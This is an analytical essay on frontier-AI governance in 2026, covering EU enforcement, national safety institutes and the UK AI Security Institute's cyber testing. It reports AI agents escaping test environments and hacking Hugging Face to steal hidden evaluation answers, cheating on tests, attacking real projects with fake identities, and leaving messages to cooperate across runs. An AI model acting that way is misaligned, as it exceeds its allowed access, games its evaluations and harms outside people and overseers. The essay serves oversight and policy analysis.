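The first real test of the EU's powers came from an accident involving two OpenAI models. In July 2026, the company confirmed that the models, which included its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Next Web reported that they did this to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers.

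Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies on July 31, two days before it could enforce the rules.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, states that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the office had sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, and included a question about whether the models ran in environments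 they could not escape from.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

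These inquiries began after the companies disclosed that something had gone wrong, not because a test score crossed a threshold. Officials then began asking whether the companies had met their duties. This is closer to how a safety agency responds to an industrial accident than to the if-then rules that Karnofsky proposed. The process has also been slow by AI standards. Nearly five months after the break-in, the Commission was still reading the answers.

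### Does the law cover models that are still being tested?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape from a test. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption appears in two places. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a separate article excludes such activities from the whole Act. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during testing.

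The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would be odd wording if the duty began only once the model was on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers must also notify the Commission when they learn that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen well before release.

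The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents acted on real systems, but OpenAI could reply that it meant to test them in a closed environment and that they reached the outside world by accident.

Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market. If customers in Europe could already use Sol in July, an exemption for models "before they are placed on the market" would not obviously protect OpenAI's tests of it. An unreleased model would be a harder case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under the Act's preamble, models a company uses only inside its own business can fall outside the rules if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might well affect people's rights, but the drafters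 were probably not thinking of that case.

OpenAI could also object on timing, because the break-in took place in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission's power to fine it did not. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, but it has no rule about conduct from before August 2. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak risk assessment continued after that date. It could also fine either company for giving false or incomplete answers to its recent requests, regardless of whether it can fine them for the original incidents.

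Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and a case there could take years. If the judges accept the lawyers' broad reading of the exemption, the EU will have little power over a model until its developer puts it on the market. The Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do damage before then. Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, and an evaluation done only shortly before release would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

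Political pressure could also affect how far the Commission goes. According to The Next Web, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction. The Commission might prefer binding promises of better containment and outside testing, which would avoid a long court case and could still make the companies' tests safer.

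The new powers have at least strengthened the Commission's position in such talks. Before they took effect in August, the EU had to ask Anthropic for months to share its Mythos model, and the company agreed in June. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, noted that the Commission can now fine a company just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. American developers can still object to what the Commission concludes from a test.

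## What can the national safety institutes do, and what can they not?

The safety institutes of Britain, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France can test AI models, improve testing methods and advise their governments. None can make a developer hand over a model, change it or keep it off the market. The EU's AI Office has such powers because it is also a regulator. Britain's institute is the most developed of the five, and British politicians are now debating whether it needs legal backing.

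### Five institutes compared

| | Britain | Canada | South Korea | Singapore | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Basic Act | Government decision | Government decision |
| Host | Central government | Federal innovation ministry | ETRI, a state research institute | Nanyang Technological University | Prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry |
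| Money and staff | £100 million for the original taskforce; over 100 technical experts | C$50 million over five years | About 30 staff planned at launch | S$50 million for the host center | Staff of four existing bodies |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Published work | Evaluations, testing software, research | Research, joint tests | Research, joint tests | Research, joint tests | Joint tests |
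| Power to act on a finding | None | None | None, but the science minister can give orders | None | None, but the EU's AI Office has powers |

The hosts and budgets come from government announcements. The sums are hard to compare because Singapore's S$50 million went to a university center that also works on privacy technology, and Britain's £100 million was only initial funding. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the national safety or evaluation institutes they surveyed had enforcement powers.

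South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis, since the AI Basic Act lets the science minister run one. The other four exist only by government decision, and a later government could close them without changing the law. But the Act gives the Korean institute no powers, so if it found a dangerous model, it would have to rely on the minister to act.

France assembled its institute, INESIA, from existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. This was quick and cheap, but the staff still belong to organizations with other work to do.

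Canada now calls its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, and promises in its 2026 strategy to expand it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research while another does research for the government, and that the National Research Council had recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialization. Canada's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

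### Why Singapore invests in research

Singapore publishes a lot of testing guidance. Its AI Verify toolkit is one of the few from any government that names specific technical attacks for testers to try. Companies are free to ignore all of this guidance. Schwab and colleagues found one firm commitment in Singapore's work on evaluation, a promise in the 2023 national strategy that the government itself would test frontier models.

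Singapore's best-known contribution is a research agenda. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions. The result, published that May, was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides the field into three kinds of work:

- Development: how to specify what an AI system should do, build it that way and verify the result.
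- Assessment: how to measure the risks of a system, including what it could do in the wrong hands.
- Control: how to monitor a system after release and intervene when it goes wrong.

Several layers of defense are meant to keep a failure in one of them from leading to disaster. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about weapons. A trial with people new to laboratory work would then test whether they could still get useful help from it, and later monitoring might catch users who got around the refusals.

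The Consensus also suggests that rivals could cooperate on ways to evaluate risks and verify safety claims. A company gains little competitive advantage from better methods, so it can share them without helping its competitors much, as aircraft manufacturers do with safety information. This argument is weaker for other kinds of safety research because, for example, a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

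Singapore is unlikely to build a frontier model or be able to force changes to someone else's. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped organize the conference, told WIRED that Singapore gets along with both East and West and knows that other countries will build the most powerful AI, so it has an interest in getting them to talk to each other. Research also gives a small country some influence for little money, because a good test from a Singaporean university would work as well in California or Beijing. And because Singapore depends on trade, it benefits if companies everywhere trust the same tests.

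The Consensus is an agreement among researchers about what to study. It does not bind governments or companies, and it sets no threshold. Even if it improves the tests, governments will still have to decide what to do with the results.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The survey by Schwab and colleagues shows that institutes without powers are normal among middle powers. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only the original texts as evidence, recorded where a completed search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

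They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, 22% of which were in binding law. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding. Four of those six required somebody to carry out an evaluation, and only two applied to the company that built the model.

Most of the 136 provisions let organizations assess themselves, and 30 allowed for an independent assessor. The great majority of the provisions that called for safety testing did not specify what would count as a failure. Trials that compare people with and without a model's help, like the hypothetical one with the novices, appeared in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and a description of the British institute's methods.

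Eleven of the jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Governments were creating duties for developers much more slowly than they were building up their ability to test.

The study's summary concludes that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea complicates this conclusion because it also imposes duties for the largest models. Schwab and colleagues count those duties as risk assessment, and use "evaluation" only for measuring what a model does or checking claims about it.

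That still leaves a contradiction, because the detailed results count Article 30 of the Korean act as a binding evaluation provision that reaches developers. But Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to get advance verification or certification for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as medical care or hiring. A company that tries and fails has arguably complied, and the article is not aimed specifically at frontier models. The summary is therefore right that only the EU has a firm duty to test a frontier model, but it goes too far if it means that Korean law has nothing on testing.

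The study has other limits. It records only what the texts say, so it can't show whether a body with strong powers on paper has the staff to use them. It leaves out defense and national security, where some governments may have unpublished rules. Its categories draw heavily on EU law, which is partly why the EU looks complete. It may also understate the influence of institutes without legal powers. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Britain's institute probably has more influence than the study suggests.

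### What Britain's institute has achieved

The AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do, tries to break their safeguards and studies how much the models help people with dangerous tasks. Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech in October 2026 that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They add that safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools, and that it has recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

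A national safety institute can also warn the head of government and get a quick response. In a letter dated November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and used the occasion to announce new principles for AI safety.

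All of this depends on the companies' cooperation, which has failed before. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons science committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. The committee considered this a breach of what had been agreed at Bletchley Park and wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused. Access has evidently improved since then, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has again been under threat.

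Suppose the British institute ran the trial with the novices and the model exceeded the threshold. The institute could tell the developer, suggest better filters and warn ministers. If the developer replied that its own tests showed no danger and released the model anyway, the institute could do nothing more, and ministers would have no law designed for such a case.

The institute also needs some oversight. AI agents misbehaved in several tests that summer, including the institute's, as Narayan (2026) acknowledged to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. Schwab and colleagues reported nineteen unauthorized actions across ten test runs. Rules for containing models during tests would have to cover public testers as well as companies.

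### The testing law that lapsed

Britain came close to giving the institute backing in law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute more independent of ministers. But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government was delaying its AI bill to align with the Trump administration.

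The Guardian reported on September 18, 2026 that the government under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, had explored a law on testing before release, but the plan lapsed. Such a law could have secured access to the models. But a developer could still have released a model that did badly in testing, unless Parliament had also set a threshold and given somebody the power to enforce it.

Narayan has since resisted calls for a new bill, partly by arguing that existing law goes further than people think. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training, and a developer with licenses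 for its data can go ahead.

Copyright also has little to do with safety. A model trained only on licensed textbooks could still help someone make a weapon. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### The committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

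The committee listed ten gaps:

1. No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds.
2. No statutory powers to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the internal use of models before release.
5. No requirement to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
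8. Too few safeguards for irreversible releases.
9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Much of the list, including access to models, independent checks, incident reports and whistleblowers, would help the government find out what is going on inside a company. That information would be of limited use without thresholds to judge it by. The committee thinks the government should set these thresholds, answerable to Parliament and advised by scientists, because setting them means deciding how much risk society should accept. At present the companies set them in their own safety frameworks.

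Requiring evidence of safety before release would be a larger change than it sounds, because it would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as a default prohibition would.

Like the EU's powers, a British power to halt deployment would cover sales but not training abroad. It would also do little about a model whose weights are already public, since people can keep their copies, which is why irreversible releases have their own entry. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

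The committee does not think new powers alone would be enough. It also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for violations, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure that convention in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion, though it dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI. It found that many British regulators deal with some part of the problem but no single body coordinates them, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. It called for a new oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott's *Human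 rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reported. That job is much broader than testing frontier models, and the institute might be poorly suited to it.

### How the government has responded

As of December 7, 2026, the British government does not appear to have published a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*. It normally has two months to respond, which would make the reply due in mid-January. Ministers have said a good deal in the meantime, but not all of it is consistent.

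In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she questioned the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired a public research agency. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

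Burnham went furthest, on November 30, when he gave MPs four principles: AI must remain under human control; developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly; independent experts must be able to check how well companies manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories; and AI should be used for good. Byrne said these echoed his committee's report, and they do cover independent verification and incident reporting. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation leading up to the G20 presidency, and did not commit to a British law.

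Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with this, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence published by an outside evaluator. He answered that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now wanted governments to intervene.

Less than a week later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent testing. He warned on the BBC on December 6 that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to overseas technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). His remarks followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says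 UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

Reynolds and Burnham can both be right only if independent verification comes from an international agreement or remains voluntary. An agreement could take years, and Britain already has voluntary verification.

### The case for keeping institutes advisory

The main argument is about access. Narayan had already suggested to MPs that a law could put the institute's voluntary access at risk. Reynolds fears that companies would go further and keep their new models out of Britain, leaving the institute with less to test and British businesses without the models.

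A related argument is that an advisory role builds trust with developers. If a bad result can block a product, the developer has strong reasons to bring in lawyers, dispute the method and show testers no more than the law requires. When the institute can only advise, the developer's engineers can discuss a weakness openly and fix it. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that this approach works.

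Giving the institute legal powers might also make it harder to hire good researchers. Its recruits accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere, presumably because they wanted to study the most advanced models, and they might be less keen to prepare evidence for an appeal. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way.

### The case for giving them powers

Voluntary arrangements work while the company and the institute agree. The committee is worried about what happens when they disagree. A company under pressure from its competitors could refuse access to the model that most needs testing.

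In his October speech, Narayan unintentionally made a good argument for giving safety institutes legal powers. He recalled that Britain's early laws on child labor in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. He took this to show that expertise matters as well as law. But the inspectors also had the legal power to enter factories without the owner's consent.

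The warning about access also depends on which power Parliament creates. A duty to share models before release would change little for a company that already shares them. Leaving the British market over such a duty would lose the company a lot of revenue, although it might still leave to discourage other countries from imposing the same duty. A power to block releases is more threatening, because one bad test result could cost the company all its British sales.

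The EU's experience with Mythos is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic agreed to share the model shortly before the EU could have fined it for refusing. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain. A British law also couldn't help if the US government were the obstacle, because a company could hardly defy an order like the one Washington gave Anthropic in June in order to comply with a British statute.

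### Powers without turning the institute into a regulator

Parliament could leave the institute as it is and give the powers to another body. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch already investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces rules. Pilots and airlines can speak more freely to investigators who aren't there to punish them. The separation might not reassure an AI company much if the institute passed its findings straight to the regulator, though the company's staff would still be dealing with scientists.

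The most promising arrangement for Britain seems to be a law that guarantees the institute's access and requires companies to report incidents, while ministers or a regulator decide whether to restrict a model. This would address the committee's main complaint without asking researchers to make those decisions. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds, or each decision would restart the argument about what counts as dangerous.

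Existing regulators could do some of this now. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial supervisors often puts real pressure on banks, even though it creates no new legal duty, because those supervisors already oversee them. If the institute found that a model made it much easier to break into banks, the supervisors could press banks to strengthen their defenses. This would protect the likely victims, but the developer could keep selling the model.

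Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to undergo checks before release and again after a major update. Any of the five governments could refuse to buy a model that its institute had not tested. A company that didn't want the contract could ignore the rule, but most of the leading developers are eager to sell to governments.

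## How does an institute judge that a threshold has been met, and how far can it be trusted?

A safety institute designs tasks that represent the feared harm, runs the AI model on them several times, and compares the results with what people or earlier models can do. If the model succeeds, the institute can be fairly sure the model has at least that ability. The institute learns much less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with more attempts or better tools.

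Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on December 1, 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, while an older model had failed every time. AISI said the successes supported OpenAI's rating of the two models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a threshold that OpenAI had written.

### How testers turn a harm into a score

Testers start with a description of the harm. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal. This definition is more precise than "meaningfully assist" in the Seoul text, but testers still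 have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong the protection must be.

Testers then choose safer tasks as proxies for the harm. AISI grades a set of narrow cyber tasks by the skill they require. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually need an expert. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover from mistakes.

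AISI used to rely more on puzzles from public hacking contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included anyone watching for intruders. The institute therefore began designing its own cyber ranges around the ways it thought AI might cause harm.

A test is also less useful if the model was trained on the answers. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models in the December report, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had trained on some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute can largely avoid this problem by keeping its ranges private.

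The institute needs access to the model, which in Britain depends on the developer's consent. The results depend on which version the developer provides, for how long and with which protections. A model that refuses to help with hacking may still be capable of it, so AISI switches off the filters when measuring ability.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. Testers give the model suitable tools, try different prompts and let it work for longer. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier cyber tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones, and has found that results keep improving with larger token budgets. The model's apparent limits may therefore partly reflect how much the testers were willing to spend.

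A score means little without a baseline. In the hypothetical trial of laboratory novices, the baseline was the group with only textbooks and a search engine. For cyber ranges, AISI estimates how long a person would need, which was about 20 hours for an earlier range. It also compares new models with older ones, and found that on its narrow tasks GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. This comparison gives governments a rough idea of how soon anyone will be able to download an ability that only a few companies now control.

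Finally, the institute states how uncertain the result is and reports it to the developer and the government. Developers may publish some of the findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes AISI's tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. The institute's own publications can come much later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the public first learned how it did on the hardest range almost three months later.

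### The cyber test of December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate way in.

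Zero Energy imitates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and use a way into such a network on its own.

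| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | None |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | None |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, although building a test is a different task from passing it.

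Both Astra models had perfect scores, so only time and cost show the progress between them. OpenAI released them about eleven weeks apart, and in that time the median cost fell by around 60%. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with either model. But testing without safeguards is the right way to check for the Critical threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model is able to do.

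Zero Energy also had no security team watching for intruders and responding, only automated security controls. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice, kept their access or caused real damage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the lack of defenders matters. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it averaged only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%.

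AISI also set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords or other credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of Zero Energy will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately, to give separate results for breaking in and moving around inside.

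The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. According to AISI, this gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to navigate. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed.

### Who wrote the threshold and who decided what followed?

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it first published in December 2023, and was also the first to judge that a model had met the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

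On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, after its experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and monitoring among the protections it had added, and the company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we determined" that the model meets the threshold.

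AISI confirmed part of OpenAI's measurement on December 1, after both models were on sale. By then OpenAI had set the threshold, judged that its models had crossed it and chosen the consequence. AISI had no power to decide whether OpenAI could release either model. The British government's cybersecurity agency responded by telling organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

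The policy delayed parts of OpenAI's development and release of Astra by several weeks. But the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, so an accident was at least partly responsible for the delay. OpenAI resumed its large training run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements.

OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. When it tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. That left about one in twelve of Astra's requests for the other filters and monitoring to catch. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". AISI ran Zero Energy without the safeguards, so the result cannot confirm or contradict that conclusion.

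The result also supports the Critical rating less directly than it may seem. AISI linked the result to the part of the definition about planning and carrying out a new attack, from start to finish, on a well-protected target. The setup error gave the models a foothold, so they may have skipped part of such an attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets".

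Irregular, AISI and OpenAI may have meant different things by a "hardened" target. The rating looks reasonable when OpenAI's experiments on real software are added to AISI's result. But a rating that depends on a word with no agreed meaning is easier to defend when a developer applies it voluntarily to its own model. If a government tried to use the same definition to keep a model off the market, the developer's lawyers would surely challenge that word first.

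### How little a failed test proves

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in ten independent runs. A minister might conclude that it cannot do the task, or can do it only very rarely. Let p be the true probability that the model succeeds in a single run. The probability that it fails all ten times is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

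(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The model could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the limit for other numbers of runs:

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
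| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AISI often gives a model five attempts at each narrow task. Five failures on one task are very weak evidence that the model cannot do it, but an average over dozens of tasks is more informative.

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing every run of a ten-run test. An attacker who used it against fifty similar companies would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts and warn each other, which would reduce the danger, but a simulation without defenders cannot measure by how much.

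Successes are much more informative. By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least about 78%. Even one success would have shown that the model could do it, assuming the test worked as intended.

More runs would narrow the range after a failure. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, 299 runs would come to about $50,000. The real figure would probably be higher, because a model that fails may continue until it has used up its budget, but a government could still afford it.

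More runs do not help if the test itself is flawed. The calculation accounts only for chance, and a model that lacks a necessary tool or has an unsuitable prompt may fail ten or a thousand times for the same reason. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol was clearly capable of hacking, as it had averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks.

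### Short access and late tests

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Testers can complete many runs in four days by running copies of a model side by side, but they have little time to learn from the results, for example by correcting a setup error and starting again, or by trying a different prompt after a failure. Slower models leave even less time for this. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, only two consecutive runs would fit into four days.

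The test also came late. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, four days after AISI's testing ended, and launched the model at about the same time. If the institute had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had only days to change its plans. The system card also has a section on the use of the model inside OpenAI, and a test shortly before release does little to make that use safe.

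OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the company's models also compromised parts of its research systems. It also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before internal use, but the company runs that check itself.

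Tests of what a model tends to do are less settled than tests of what it can do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very difficult cyber tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI used a different simulation, which resembled the incident in its own tests that July, and Astra attacked simulated software projects in 29.2% of the runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). No real systems were involved.

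These figures are consistent because they come from different situations. But OpenAI's result alone would have given too favorable an impression of the model. This is a good argument for outside testing and against relying on any one test of a model's behavior. Models are also increasingly likely to identify a situation as a possible test, so their behavior in a test may be a poorer guide to what they do elsewhere.

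### The institute's own testing accident

In July 2026, AISI's testing caused a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

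In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on somebody being careful.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's had. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the agents' full ability. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened, since agents behaved the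 same way in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute, a public body responsible for studying dangerous AI behavior, did not know for up to three days that its own tests were producing such behavior. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed it on July 28. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

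In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. Those runs were not independent, so the calculation for ten failures would not apply to them. Successes could also mislead, since a later agent might do well only because an earlier one had helped it.

The setup error in Zero Energy and the faulty prompts show that even a skilled institute can make a task harder or easier than it intended. To its credit, AISI disclosed both problems itself. Readers of the December results could allow for the head start only because AISI had reported it. AISI also planned to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review the July incident.

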